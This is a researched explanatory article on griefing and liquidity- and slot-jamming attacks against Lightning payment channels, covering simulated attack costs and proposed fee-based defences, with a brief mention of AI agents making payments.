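# Griefing and Liquidity Jamming on Payment Channels, and What They Mean for AI Agent Payments

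## How a payment channel works and how an unfinished payment blocks it

A payment channel network moves cryptocurrency without writing every payment to a blockchain, the shared public ledger of a currency such as Bitcoin. The best-known example, the Lightning Network, runs on top of Bitcoin. In October 2020, Lightning had more than 14,000 nodes (participating computers) and 37,000 channels, which together held about 1,100 bitcoin (Mizrahi and Zohar, 2020, *Congestion Attacks in Payment Channel Networks*).

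Anyone on a payment channel network can start a payment, leave it unfinished, and so freeze strangers' money along its route. The owners eventually get their money back, but they cannot use it in the meantime, and the attacker pays almost nothing. Developers described the problem in 2015, and in August 2026 Bitcoin Optech (2026), a newsletter for Bitcoin engineers, still described the attack as free for the attacker. The question now matters beyond Lightning because AI agents (programs that act for a user with little supervision) have begun to make payments too, some of them through x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for web requests.

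### Channels and conditional payments

Bitcoin adds one block of transactions about every ten minutes, so it handles roughly ten transactions a second, while card networks handle thousands (Gangwal, Gangavalli and Thirupathi, 2022, *A Survey of Layer-Two Blockchain Protocols*). A payment channel avoids this limit by letting two parties lock funds on the blockchain once and then update the split between them privately. If each puts in five units and the first pays the second one unit, both sign a new balance of four and six. They can do this thousands of times, and only the last balance has to reach the blockchain, when one of them closes the channel.

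Each signed version, which Lightning developers call a commitment transaction, is a valid Bitcoin transaction that either party could publish. This protects each side if the other disappears or refuses to cooperate. Bitcoin Optech's *V3 commitments* explains that the transaction records the settled balances and any payments still pending between the two.

Most people who want to pay each other share no channel, so a payment usually crosses several. Routing nodes forward it through their channels for a fee. They do not have to trust the sender, the receiver or one another, because each step uses a hashed timelock contract (HTLC), a conditional payment that settles if someone reveals a secret before a deadline and otherwise returns to the payer. Gangwal and colleagues give an example in which A pays C through B:

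1. C makes up a secret and sends A its hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the secret but nobody can turn back into it.
2. A locks the amount, plus a fee, in the channel with B. B can take the money only by showing the secret that matches the hash.
3. B locks a slightly smaller amount in the channel with C on the same condition, with an earlier deadline.
4. C shows B the secret and collects. B now knows the secret, shows it to A and collects in turn.

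The promises are made from sender to receiver, and the secret passes back from receiver to sender to settle them. B cannot collect A's money without paying C, because B learns the secret only when C uses it to claim payment from B.

B's fee is the difference between what B receives and what B passes on, so B earns it only if the payment goes through. The fees are tiny. Lightning Labs' LND, the most widely used Lightning software according to Mizrahi and Zohar's 2020 estimate, has a default fee of one satoshi (a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) plus one millionth of the amount, so forwarding 100,000 satoshis earns 1.1 satoshis. If C rejects the payment, or a channel further along lacks the funds, the nodes cancel the HTLCs one after another and A recovers everything, fees included. This helps honest payers, who may have to try several routes because they cannot see how much money each distant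 channel has available. But it also means that a sender pays no fees for a payment they never intend to finish.

### Why deadlines add up

If C neither reveals the secret nor cancels the payment, A and B can only wait until the timelock, a deadline counted in blocks, expires.

B needs its refund to come before A's. Bitcoin Optech's *CLTV expiry delta* describes the danger. If A could reclaim its money first, A could take the refund, and C could then reveal the secret and collect from B, leaving B to pay C out of its own pocket. To prevent this, B gives C a deadline some blocks earlier than the one A gave B. This gap, called the CLTV expiry delta, gives B time to get a refund transaction into the blockchain if its neighbours stop cooperating. Every routing node needs such a gap, so the deadlines get later at each hop from the receiver back to the sender.

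If each node on a ten-hop route requires a margin of 40 blocks, the margins total 400 blocks, or about 67 hours at ten minutes a block. LND's default margin was 40 blocks when Mizrahi and Zohar wrote, but it is now 80, according to Lightning Labs' *Configuration of a Routing Node*. At 80 blocks per hop, the same route totals 800 blocks, or about five and a half days. The usual limit on the total is 2,016 blocks, about two weeks, which the Lightning specification has listed as the default maximum since 2023. Long routes can come close to this limit. Optech's example of 20 hops at 100 blocks each totals 2,000.

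A longer margin gives a node more time to rescue its money, but it also prolongs every stall, whether deliberate or caused by a node going offline. In 2023 developers discussed longer margins as protection against replacement cycling, an attack that keeps a node's refund transaction out of the blockchain until it is too late. Shorter margins can make congestion attacks easier. Mizrahi and Zohar point out that this happened when LND cut its margin from 144 blocks to 40 in March 2019, because a single payment could then cross more channels before reaching the limit on total lock time.

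### Why slots are scarce

Long deadlines matter more because a channel can hold only a limited number of pending payments. The commitment transaction grows with each HTLC and must stay small enough to publish, so Lightning allows at most 483 pending HTLCs in each direction of a channel. At that number, the message carrying the signatures for a new balance still fits within the protocol's size limit, and a party who catches the other publishing an outdated balance can still claim all the funds in one transaction. Mizrahi and Zohar note that Raiden, a comparable network on Ethereum, allows only 160 because of the fees Ethereum charges for computation.

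Each of these limited places is a slot, and a payment of a few cents takes up one, just as a payment of thousands of dollars does.

Many channels allow far fewer than 483 pending payments. LND still defaults to 483, but Core Lightning defaults to 30 and lets operators choose up to 483, according to the July 2026 edition of its *lightningd-config*. The Lightning Development Kit (LDK), a library for building Lightning applications, defaults to 50 in the version documented in docs.rs' *lightning 0.1.5*. That version also caps the total value of incoming pending payments at 10 per cent of the channel's capacity, which limits what a node could lose if it stayed offline too long.

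A newer type of channel, the zero-fee commitment channel, lowers the maximum number of HTLCs. Its commitment transaction carries no fee, and a small second transaction pays the fee if someone has to publish the commitment transaction. Bitcoin nodes relay this kind of commitment transaction only up to 10,000 virtual bytes (a measure of size), which leaves room for 114 HTLCs in each direction, less than a quarter of the old limit. Developers added the type to the Lightning specification in 2026, and LDK's developers have moved it out of its test phase. Bitcoin Optech (2026) reported in May that support in Eclair, another Lightning implementation, is experimental and off by default.

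A lower limit would probably make a channel only slightly easier to fill, since filling 483 slots with tiny payments already costs so little. Mizrahi and Zohar point out that a higher limit would make settlement transactions too large for the blockchain, and that an attacker could simply create more payments to fill the extra slots.

### Why nobody knows whom to blame

Lightning hides the route of a payment from the nodes that carry it. In this method, called onion routing, the sender chooses the whole path and encrypts the forwarding instructions in layers, and each node removes one layer. Under *BOLT #4*, the part of the Lightning specification that covers routing, a forwarding node learns which node passed it the payment and which node comes next. It cannot learn who else is on the route, how long the route is or its own position on it. Deadlines shrink at each hop, which could reveal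 some of this information, so senders may pad them.

This protects privacy but makes it harder to hold the right node responsible for a stalled payment. When a payment stalls, B sees that C has not answered. B can't tell whether C is withholding the secret or is a router waiting for someone further along, or whether A started the payment or only passed it on.

### Griefing and jamming

Griefing means harming others at little cost to oneself and without stealing their money. The word comes from video games, where it describes players who spoil the game for others. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it a measure. The griefing factor is the victims' loss divided by the attacker's cost:

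griefing factor = loss to victims ÷ cost to attacker

*Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) defines a system's griefing factor as N if an attacker can give up $1 to make others lose $N. If the attacker loses nothing or makes a profit, the factor is infinite. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, from the Kleros Cooperative, gives an example in which Alice can forgo $1 to deprive Bob of $2, so her griefing factor is 2. The measure is useful because designers can calculate it without knowing why anyone would attack. When the factor is high, even a weak motive, such as a grudge or a small bribe, could be enough to prompt an attack.

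The griefing factor of an unfinished payment grows with the length of its route. Suppose someone sends one unit to themselves across 20 channels and then lets the payment hang. The first channel locks the sender's own unit, and each of the other 19 locks a unit belonging to a routing node. If everyone loses *r* per day on each idle unit, then after *T* days the attacker has lost *rT* and the routing nodes have lost 19*rT*. The griefing factor is 19, whatever the values of *r* and *T*. It is higher if we also count the fees routing nodes lose on payments they have to turn away, and it has no upper limit if the attacker had no other use for the money. However, the attacker has to pay to open channels on the blockchain. The published simulations include estimates of this expense.

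Tying up channels this way is called jamming, and Bitcoin Optech's *Channel jamming attacks* distinguishes two forms. Liquidity jamming ties up a channel's funds, as in the example above, so the attacker needs money in proportion to the harm. Slot jamming fills a channel's slots for pending payments, which takes very little money because the payments can be tiny. Each payment occupies a slot in every channel it crosses, so 483 small payments sent through 20 channels take up 9,660 slots. Once its slots are full, a channel can't take new payments, even if it has plenty of money left.

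Jamming can also be slow or fast. A slow jammer holds a few payments open for a long time, relying on the long deadlines. A fast jammer sends payments that fail quickly and replaces each one as it fails. None of these payments looks suspicious on its own, since honest payments often fail quickly too. A charge for the time a payment stays open would deter slow jamming but cost a fast jammer very little, so proposed defences often combine two mechanisms.

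### A problem older than the network

Rusty Russell, a Lightning developer, described this attack on the project's mailing list on 20 August 2015, before Lightning was open to the public. In his post, *Loop attack with onion routing* (Russell, 2015), an attacker routes a payment back to a channel of their own and then withholds the secret. The attacker has to lock up some bitcoin, "but so does every node in the path", and because of onion routing, the culprit can always claim there was another hop. Russell suggested peeling the onion when a payment took too long. Each node would tell the previous one where it had sent the payment, and the last honest node would have to prove that it had closed its channel with the offender.

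Joseph Poon, co-author of the paper that proposed Lightning, replied the same day and was less troubled. In *Loop attack with onion routing*, Poon (2015) argued that the lock-up "can be defined as a feature", since the risks become clearer if everyone expects from the start that their coins may stay locked until the deadline. Nine days later, a contributor who signed as CJP (2015) sided with Russell. CJP described what amounts to the griefing factor, without using the term, by writing that the attack did far more damage to the network than to the attacker, especially if the attacker could choose a very long route. In 2017 the problem came up on the Lightning specification's public issue tracker, this time as a question of filling a channel with small payments.

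### Three properties behind the problem

Mizrahi and Zohar trace the vulnerability to three properties of payment channel networks, and each of them is there for a good reason.

Neighbours do not have to trust each other, because either can settle any pending payment on the blockchain. This requires room in a transaction for every pending payment, so slots are limited. Neighbours who trusted each other could keep a running tab with no such limit, but each would risk the other not paying.

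Deadlines are long because a node needs time to respond if its partner closes a channel in the middle of a payment, and shortening that time exposes the node to theft. Bitcoin's limited scripting language also forces the deadlines to add up along the route. This part of the problem depends on the underlying blockchain, and a different design could help most here.

Payment routes are private, and Russell's onion-peeling proposal would have made it possible to assign blame for a late payment only by exposing its route, even if the payment was honest. Developers have since proposed upfront fees, deposits and other remedies, but according to Optech, none had gained wide support by April 2021.

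## Attack costs measured on simulated copies of the network

Because jamming a live network harms its users, researchers have mostly estimated the cost on copies, apart from a test with real funds in 2020. Every Lightning node builds a map of the public network from announcements that nodes pass on to one another. The map lists each public channel with its capacity, fees and timelock margin. Researchers save a snapshot of the map and calculate which channels an attacker could block and at what cost. The calculation also depends on how the two owners of a channel split its money and how many pending payments they allow. The map doesn't show either, so each study makes assumptions about them.

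### Freezing most of the 2020 network

Mizrahi and Zohar took their snapshot of the network on 21 September 2020. They tried the attack on a few real Lightning nodes in a private test network, then simulated it on the snapshot. Their attacker joins as a newcomer, opens channels and fills the slots in other people's channels with tiny payments. The attack had to keep each channel blocked for at least three days.

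Nodes do not publish their slot limits, so Mizrahi and Zohar inferred which software each node ran from its public settings and assumed that it kept the default limit. The default was 483 for LND and 30 for the other two main implementations, C-Lightning (now Core Lightning) and Eclair. They estimated that 91.3 per cent of nodes ran LND.

The attacker could freeze 20 per cent of the network's capacity with 68 channels and 90 per cent with 1,030. Freezing most of the network's money for three days took less than half a bitcoin, including money the attacker would get back. The network held about 1,100 bitcoin at the time, so each bitcoin the attacker committed froze more than a thousand belonging to others. The ratio was only 19 in the earlier example of one payment sent across 20 channels, because that attack locked funds instead of filling slots.

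Blocking channels for six days cost little more than blocking them for one, because the attacker needed only slightly more channels. The attacker could also repeat the attack through the same channels without paying to open new ones.

Mizrahi and Zohar also measured how much of the network an attacker could disconnect. Before the attack, more than 97 per cent of all pairs of nodes could reach each other. An attacker with 32 channels could disconnect 23 per cent of the pairs, and one with 385 channels could disconnect half. Payments would probably fail more often than this, because Lightning software stops after trying a handful of routes, even if another route exists.

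Isolating a single node was cheaper still. An attacker with 151 channels could cut off a hub with 774 channels for three days, and one with 405 channels could do the same to an operator whose 25 nodes held 22.2 per cent of the network's liquidity. Most nodes have very few channels, so an attacker would need far fewer to isolate them.

### How default settings lowered the price

Two changes to default settings had made the 2020 attack cheaper. LND cut its timelock margin from 144 blocks to 40, and at a 2018 meeting in Adelaide, Lightning developers agreed on a maximum lock time of 2,016 blocks, higher than some implementations had allowed.

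At 144 blocks per hop, a payment reaches the 2,016-block maximum after 14 hops, leaving no time to hold it open. At 40 blocks per hop, a route of 20 hops, the longest the protocol allows, uses only 800 blocks. An attacker could therefore jam more channels with each payment and hold it for longer.

The new defaults spread because few operators change them. In the September 2020 snapshot, 82.7 per cent of the announced margins matched the default of one of the three implementations. Mizrahi and Zohar compared snapshots taken over 18 months and found that the 40-block margin gradually replaced the 144-block one. The attack generally became easier over the same months, apart from a slight reversal starting in May 2020.

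At LND's current default of 80 blocks per hop, a 20-hop route uses 1,600 of the 2,016 blocks. This leaves an attacker much less time to hold a long route than in 2020, so the figures for that year do not apply directly to today's network.

### Locking the money itself

An attacker who wants to tie up a channel's funds, and not only its slots, needs much more capital. Pérez-Solà, Ranchal-Pedrosa and colleagues, in *LockDown*, estimated how much on a snapshot of 9 July 2019, more than a year before Mizrahi and Zohar's. Their victim was a prominent hub with 600 channels and slightly more than 43 bitcoin. They measured the attack by what they called the attack effort ratio:

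attack effort ratio = capital the attacker needs ÷ capital the attack blocks

At a ratio of 1, the attacker must commit a bitcoin for every bitcoin blocked, which Pérez-Solà and colleagues regarded as brute force. They simulated the hub running each of the three main implementations under five assumptions about how channel owners split their money, and averaged ten runs for each combination. The attack blocked between 80 and 100 per cent of the hub's capacity, and the ratio ranged from 0.10 to 0.58. If both sides lose the same amount on each idle bitcoin, the griefing factor is the inverse of this ratio, or between about 1.7 and 10. That is far below the figure for slot jamming, but the attacker still does more harm than they suffer.

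The hub's software largely determined how long its money stayed locked. If the hub ran LND, the attacker could block 80 per cent of its capacity for almost two days and half of it for more than 16 days. If it ran Eclair, which set the lowest maximum lock time of the three, half the capacity stayed blocked for about two days. The 16-day figure applies to 2019, since it exceeds the two-week maximum lock time that later became the usual default.

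In *SCOOP*, Ababneh, Kolachala and Vishwanathan (2025) treated the attack as an optimisation problem with two versions. The attacker either spends as little as possible to reach a chosen level of congestion or causes as much congestion as possible with a fixed budget. Their congestion score rises with the share of a route's usable money that the attacker locks and with the number of channels on the route. They compared both versions with a random strategy and an earlier published one.

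The version that minimises spending, tested with budgets of 75 and 100 million satoshis (0.75 and 1 bitcoin), caused about 40 per cent more congestion than the earlier approach and was about 60 per cent more efficient, measured by the money committed for a given amount of congestion. The fixed-budget version, tested over a range of budgets, caused about 50 per cent more congestion and was about 90 per cent more efficient. At the larger budgets in that range, the attacker reached the highest possible congestion without using the whole budget, so increasing it further did not raise the amount locked.

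These gains may not hold on the real Lightning Network, because Ababneh and colleagues tested on an artificial one, with random channel capacities averaging 4 million satoshis and routes averaging six channels. Their attacker also knows the balance of every channel, which a real attacker would have to discover by sending test payments. They did not compare their strategies with slot jamming, which needs much less capital. They show that careful planning makes locking funds cheaper, but not how much an attack on Lightning would cost.

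### What the attacker gets back and what the attacker loses

An attacker needs capital to fund channels and gets it back after the attack. The attacker also pays fees to Bitcoin miners for opening and closing those channels, and never recovers them. The attacker owes no routing fees, so, as Pérez-Solà and colleagues point out, the number of payments in the attack does not affect its cost.

Riard and Naumenko estimated these costs for an attack on the whole network, measuring the damage by how many ordinary payments still got through. In their model, one well-connected sender makes 100 payments to random recipients, and each payment can try ten routes. They chose channel balances at random, made half of each balance unavailable, and gave every payment a 10 per cent chance of failing at each hop for reasons unrelated to the attack. They estimated that jamming the slots of about 14,000 well-placed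 channels, a fifth of the total, would make the network almost unusable.

They then considered an attacker who has to lock funds because nodes have protected their slots. Locking 20 per cent of the network's public capacity, which was 3,000 bitcoin when they wrote, would cut the share of payments that succeed from about 35 per cent to 3 per cent. The model is pessimistic, since almost two-thirds of payments fail in it before any attack begins.

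| Simulation | Capital returned to the attacker | On-chain fees lost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi and Zohar, slots | under 0.5 BTC, fees included | about $2.20 per channel opened | most of the network's capacity frozen for three days |
| Pérez-Solà and colleagues, funds of one hub running LND | about 10 BTC | 0.0015 BTC (about €15) | 97% of the hub's capacity blocked |
| Riard and Naumenko, slots | 0.5 to 2.8 BTC | 0.0008 to 0.0048 BTC | a fifth of channels jammed, network almost unusable |
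| Riard and Naumenko, funds | about 600 BTC | minor | successful payments down from 35% to 3% |

The capital figures for Pérez-Solà and colleagues follow from their effort ratio, and those for Riard and Naumenko from the minimum channel size and share of capacity they assume.

Attackers get their capital back, but locking it up still has a cost, because they could have used it elsewhere. Riard and Naumenko put this cost at 1 per cent a month. At that rate, holding half a bitcoin for three days costs only about 0.0005 bitcoin, but holding ten bitcoin for a month costs 0.1 bitcoin, about 65 times the fees that Pérez-Solà and colleagues count as the attacker's loss. Their figure of 15 euros is therefore a fair estimate only for an attacker with no other use for the money.

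The same charge makes locking funds across the whole network expensive. Riard and Naumenko put the cost at 3.75 bitcoin a week, but their own formula gives about 1.4 bitcoin a week, since one per cent a month on 600 bitcoin is 6 bitcoin a month. Even the lower figure is hundreds of times their estimate for slot jamming, which costs between 470,000 and 2.8 million satoshis a month in lost interest. The cost of slot jamming depends on how many channels the attacker targets, whereas the cost of locking funds depends mainly on how much money those channels hold. A defence that protects only slots could therefore still make an attack considerably more expensive.

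Large operators would pay less than these estimates because they could attack through channels they have already funded instead of opening new ones. Romiti and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Layer Deanonymization Methods in the Lightning Protocol*, grouped nodes that appeared to belong to the same owner in a snapshot of 9 September 2020. One owner controlled more than 24 per cent of the network's capacity. By their calculation, the most powerful owner could use existing funds to temporarily disable more than 40 per cent of all channels, which held about 14 per cent of total capacity. Where they could not tell who had funded a channel, they assumed that its two owners each held half of the funds.

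An attacker who blocks a competitor's channels might also earn fees from payments that move to the attacker's own channels. *Griefing-Penalty* (2020) simulates this on twelve snapshots of the network covering a year from September 2019, with budgets from 3,000 satoshis to 3 bitcoin. For payments averaging 10,000 satoshis, the attacker's fee income rose in proportion to the budget. The return was never negative, partly because *Griefing-Penalty* leaves out the cost of opening channels and an attacker on today's Lightning pays no penalty. Riard and Naumenko doubt that stolen fees alone would justify a long attack, since others could block the attacker's channels in the same way. They think the fees could cover part of the cost for an attacker with another motive, but they did not estimate how much.

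None of these estimates includes the attacker's labour or skill.

### What has changed by 2026

On-chain fees have fallen since the 2020 estimate. Kumar (2026), in *What Does It Cost to Force-Close a Lightning Channel?*, added up the on-chain costs, from opening to closing, of the public channels that closed between 2019 and October 2026. The median cost was 12,750 satoshis for channels that closed in 2020 and 785 for those that closed in 2026. At these medians, the 1,030 channels in Mizrahi and Zohar's largest attack would have cost about 0.13 bitcoin in 2020 and would cost about 0.008 now.

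This part of the cost depends on demand for blockchain space, not on Lightning's defences. The median was above 6,000 satoshis for channels that closed in 2023 and 2024. Riard and Naumenko assumed the minimum fee rate and noted that lasting high fees would make the attack proportionally more expensive. But an attacker who can wait can open channels when fees are low.

*Does Client Diversity Protect the Lightning Network?* (Kumar, 2026) reports that public channels held about 3,700 bitcoin on 4 October 2026, more than three times the 2020 total. The number of channels rose only from 37,000 in October 2020 to 40,353 at the end of October 2026, so the average channel now holds about three times as much money. Since the price of slot jamming depends on the number of channels, an attacker who filled the same number of slots would now probably freeze more money than in 2020. LND nodes still hold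 84 per cent of public capacity, so LND's defaults still apply to most of the network's money.

Kumar's papers measure the network and its costs but do not simulate jamming. They show that fees and the amount of money per channel, two inputs to the 2020 estimate, have changed in the attacker's favour, while LND's longer timelock margin works against the attacker. Estimating the combined effect would require a new simulation.

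### What a snapshot leaves out

Channel balances are hidden, so Pérez-Solà and colleagues tried five ways of dividing the money in each channel. For a hub running LND, the effort ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.29. The capital an attacker needs would vary by almost half, but the attack remained effective in every case. Slot jamming depends even less on balances, because each channel needs only enough money to carry tiny payments. The slot limits are a greater uncertainty for that attack, since blocking a node whose operator had lowered the limit from 483 to 30 would take far fewer payments.

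The simulations leave out private channels. Their owners do not announce them, and many belong to mobile wallets that reach the network through a provider's node. They become visible only when one side closes a channel without the other's cooperation (a force close). Kumar traced these closures and found that in 2026, force closes outside the public network outnumbered public ones by 3.4 to one. The ratio does not show how many private channels exist, because the share that end in a force close is unknown, but it does suggest that simulations of the public network miss many of the people an attack would affect. If an attacker blocked a wallet provider's public channels, the provider's customers could lose their connection to the rest of the network without appearing in the results.

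A snapshot of the network also leaves out how operators react to an attack. Riard and Naumenko note that a victim could open new channels during an attack and keep trading, but the attacker could then jam those too, and the side with more capital would have the advantage. Operators might also become more cautious. *Strategic Analysis of Griefing Attack in Lightning Network* (2022) models an attacker who bribes nodes to stall payments. In the model, a routing node stops forwarding once it believes there is about a 2.5 per cent chance that the next node has taken a bribe. This implies that, at that threshold, the node would refuse about 39 honest payments to avoid one dishonest one. Simulations that count only the channels an attacker blocks would miss these refused payments.

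On 26 August 2026, the maintainers of Core Lightning told operators who could not install its security fixes to disconnect their nodes. Kumar's study of the shutdown found that 22 per cent of Core Lightning nodes went offline overnight and that a third of those were still offline five weeks later. The cause was a software problem, not jamming, so the figures cannot be used to predict how operators would respond to an attack, but they do show that many can act within a day and that some stay offline for weeks. The cost studies did not let nodes respond during the simulation, though later tests of defences did. Snapshots of the network can also go out of date quickly. The number of open public channels fell by about a fifth, from 50,219 in July 2026 to 40,353 at the end of October.

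The simulations also count frozen capacity or failed payments, which are poor measures of what victims lose. Riard and Naumenko use an average routing fee of 0.032 per cent, so a node earns 32,000 satoshis for forwarding one bitcoin. They also list losses other than fees. Routing software records which nodes fail, so a jammed node may keep losing traffic after the attack ends. A merchant who cannot accept payments loses sales, and perhaps customers. Some users also pay a watchtower, a service that watches the blockchain for cheating while they are offline, and frequent spam could use up their prepaid credit.

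Stalled payments can also end in force closes, which these simulations leave out because they assume that channels survive. The median force close in 2026 cost 925 satoshis in fees, almost five times as much as a cooperative one, and the side that closed the channel waited a median of 2.5 days for its own money. The damage can spread along a route. Kumar found 6,951 payments that had each been pending in more than one channel when those channels were force-closed, including one that appeared in 18 closures. Nearly all had timed out in every channel, but the blockchain does not record whether anyone stalled them on purpose.

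## Fees, penalties and shorter timelocks in theory

Jamming costs an attacker little because a Lightning routing node earns nothing from a payment that fails and nothing extra from one that hangs for days. Researchers and developers have proposed charging for each attempt, charging for time, taking a deposit from whoever stalls a payment, and shortening how long a payment can stay open. Any new charge creates a new way to cheat, because the money passes through nodes that do not trust one another. A proposal therefore has to specify who pays whom and when, and leave a dishonest node with little to gain.

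### A small fee for every attempt

Shikhelman and Tikhomirov (2022) argued in *Unjamming Lightning* for an unconditional fee, which a sender owes whether or not the payment succeeds. Senders would pay it on top of the normal fee, which they would still owe only for a successful payment. Like the normal fee, the unconditional fee would have a fixed part and a part proportional to the amount.

A fee high enough to deter attackers would also burden honest users, so Shikhelman and Tikhomirov aimed only to replace the income that a jammed node loses. In their simulations, a 2 per cent surcharge was enough under certain assumptions about honest traffic. In an example from Chaincode Labs' *Introducing the First Bitcoin Research Workshop*, which summarises the paper, a node that normally charges 100 coins for a successful payment would charge 2 more upfront for every attempt. An attacker who sends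 a constant stream of failing payments would pay 2 coins for each one.

Carla Kirk-Cohen, a Lightning developer, has turned the idea into a proposed change to the Lightning specification, BOLT 1052. Each node would announce its unconditional fee as a percentage of its normal fee. *Onion Message Jamming in the Lightning Network* (erickcestari, 2026) reports that 1 per cent is sufficient in simulations and that the proposal caps the fee at 10 per cent. In the discussion below that post, Kirk-Cohen says that the simulator never charged the fee. The team calculated it afterwards as 1 per cent of total fees, so the simulated payers and attackers could not react to it.

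The cap exists because a node would collect an unconditional fee even when it caused the failure itself. A node that failed payments on purpose would take the small fee, free its slot at once and commit none of its own money. If the fee were 10 per cent of the normal one, the node would have to fail 11 payments to earn as much as it does from one success, and at 1 per cent it would have to fail 101. Kirk-Cohen points out that routing nodes still have a reason to forward payments because most of their income depends on success. Senders' software also tends to avoid nodes that fail often.

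### What an honest payer would owe

If the normal fees on a route are 100 units and each attempt, successful or not, incurs a fee of 2, a payer who succeeds on the fourth attempt owes 108 units. The same payer would owe 100 today, and 102 under the new rules if the first attempt succeeded. For four attempts, the total would be 104 at BOLT 1052's 1 per cent and 140 at the 10 per cent cap.

These sums are small. Sending 100,000 satoshis through three routing nodes at LND's default rates costs 3.3 satoshis in fees. Charging 2 per cent of that fee for each of four attempts would add about a quarter of a satoshi.

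Three failures in a row should also be rare. If each attempt independently has a 20 per cent chance of failing, a payer has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts. If half of all attempts fail, one payer in eight would fail three times in a row, but the average payer would need only two attempts and owe 4 units in unconditional fees. Announcing the research in *Unjamming lightning (new research paper)*, Shikhelman (2022) concluded that the burden stays low even at that failure rate.

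Matt Corallo, another Lightning developer, objected that upfront payments "kinda kill the lightning UX" (user experience). Shikhelman replied that users could understand such fees, and that the fees would also discourage general spam and probing, in which people send test payments to discover channel balances. Corallo then asked whether a sender could test a route with a free message first and pay only on routes likely to work. Shikhelman thought this might be a good idea but did not want unconditional fees to wait for it. The fees would most affect operators who try many unlikely routes to move their own money between channels cheaply.

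A fee on failure could also let a merchant grief the payer. In the discussion of erickcestari's post, a developer who posts as roasbeef pointed out that a dishonest merchant could issue an invoice and never complete the payment, so the payer would lose a little on each retry. Roasbeef would charge the fee only when a node's traffic passes a level the node considers abusive. Kirk-Cohen doubted that fees could change fast enough, because nodes announce them through network-wide updates that are moving to a limit of one per block. Her team's plan keeps the fee low and constant and relies on other defences to limit what an attacker can occupy.

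### Does the fee compensate the victim?

*Hybrid Jamming Mitigation*, a progress report from September 2024, tested the claim that unconditional fees compensate the victim, using real Lightning software in a test network of 50 nodes. Based on simulated honest payments, the victim would earn an estimated 1,205,876 millisatoshis (thousandths of a satoshi) over two weeks without an attack. A fast jammer would owe 32,524,833 millisatoshis in unconditional fees to keep the victim's channel full over the same period. This assumes an unconditional fee of 1 per cent of a 1,000-millisatoshi base fee, so each failed payment costs 10 millisatoshis and the attack takes about 3.25 million of them.

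The post calls this a 25 per cent increase in revenue, but by its own figures the attacker's fees are about 27 times the victim's normal income. A 25 per cent increase would be only about 300,000 millisatoshis. The post's formula does produce the 32.5 million, so the mistake appears to be in the percentage.

The corrected figure strengthens the case for compensation, at least for this victim. But the node was quiet and would normally earn about 1,200 satoshis in two weeks from all its channels. If a single jammed channel with the same base fee normally earned 27 times that amount, its owner would only break even, and the owner of a busier channel would lose money. The estimate is also extrapolated from test attacks that lasted about eight minutes on average.

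Compensating routing nodes does not necessarily deter attackers. A two-week attack costs about 32,500 satoshis (0.0003 bitcoin), which is some 40 times the median on-chain cost of a channel that closed in 2026, but almost anyone could afford it. The stated goal of *Hybrid Jamming Mitigation* is only that a node under attack earns at least what it would have earned in normal operation. The money goes to routing nodes, so a merchant who could not receive payments during the attack would get nothing.

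A fee per attempt does very little against slow jamming. A slow jammer needs only one payment per slot, so filling 483 slots at 10 millisatoshis each costs about 5 satoshis. The fee would have to be about 2,500 millisatoshis, two and a half times the normal base fee, to replace the node's normal income. An honest payer would then pay that node more for a failed attempt than a small successful payment costs today. *A Hybrid Approach to Mitigating Jamming*, a design document from the same line of work, accepts this limit. It sets the fee at 1 to 2 per cent and relies on reputation between neighbours to deal with slow jams.

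### Why nobody can bill for time

The obvious answer to slow jamming is a hold fee, which grows with the time a payment stays unfinished. Whoever holds up the payment would have to pay the fee, and in a jamming attack that is usually someone at the receiving end. Lightning developer Joost Jager therefore suggested in February 2020 that nodes pay to receive a conditional payment instead of paying to offer one (quoted in Russell, 2020, *A proposal for up-front payments*). In October 2020, *Hold fees* (Teinturier, 2020) combined the two directions. The node offering a payment would pay a non-refundable fee of one millisatoshi, and the node receiving it would pay a hold fee, refunded if it settled the payment within a grace period.

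If fees depended on how long a payment took, neighbours would have to agree on that time. Suppose A forwards a payment to B, and B later cancels it. B says the cancellation went out at noon and A says it arrived at six, so they disagree about six hours of fees, and nobody else saw the message. A could sign a receipt but has no reason to, because A profits from the delay. B could publish a transaction, and the blockchain would record roughly when. But that would usually mean closing the channel, and it would not show whether B had already sent A the cancellation privately.

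The problem gets worse on longer routes. If B was waiting for C, then B owes A for a delay that C caused, and A cannot see what passed between B and C. A reply to Law (2025), in *Fee-Based Spam Prevention For Lightning*, quotes Shikhelman as saying "There is no universal clock". Shikhelman regarded charging by time as the "holy grail" of jamming defences but knew of no reasonable way to do it. Without evidence that would convince an outsider, neither a third node nor a Bitcoin script can decide who is right.

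### Fees backed by money that both sides can burn

Law's proposal relies on a shared threat instead of proof. Both parties to a channel put some money into a burn output, a part of their shared transaction that nobody can spend for 20 years, after which a miner will probably claim it. When a payment ends, each party works out who owes what. If they agree, they divide the money accordingly and remove the burn output. If they do not, either one can close the channel, and both lose the money they put in the burn output. As a result, Bitcoin Optech explains, neither party gains from breaking the rules.

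The money in the burn output covers two fees. The sender owes an upfront fee to each node that the payment reaches, and any node that delays the payment beyond its grace period owes a hold fee to everyone behind it on the route. The success fee works as it does today.

Upfront fees are easy to steal in simpler designs. Money on Lightning moves only between neighbours, so the first routing node receives the fees for everyone after it. If a payment passes through ten routing nodes with equal fees, and each upfront fee is 1 per cent of the success fee, the first node could keep all the upfront fees, fail the payment and gain 10 per cent of its normal success fee. If each upfront fee were 10 per cent, it would gain as much as its whole success fee.

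To prevent this, Law has the sender hide a different secret in the instructions for each node. The node where the payment stops passes its secret back along the route. The secret shows how far the payment travelled, so each pair of neighbours can calculate how much of the upfront money to transfer and return the rest. In the simplest version, two nodes on the same route could recognise the payment by its list of hashes, so a second version changes the values at each hop to protect privacy.

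Each node on the route passes hold fees back towards the sender and keeps a share. For a payment of 100,000 satoshis over ten channels, at a rate of 0.002 per cent an hour (about 19 per cent a year, compounded), a recipient who stalls for a day beyond the grace period owes 48 satoshis each to the sender and the nine routing nodes, or 480 in total. If the sender is an accomplice, the attacker recovers 48 and loses 432. Each routing node receives more than 40 times the 1.1 satoshis it would earn for forwarding the payment at LND's default rates.

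Hold fees work less well for tiny payments, which take up a slot but almost no capital. Law charges for the slot in the upfront fee and for idle capital in the hold fee. To deter slow slot jamming, nodes would have to set a minimum hourly charge for every payment, however small.

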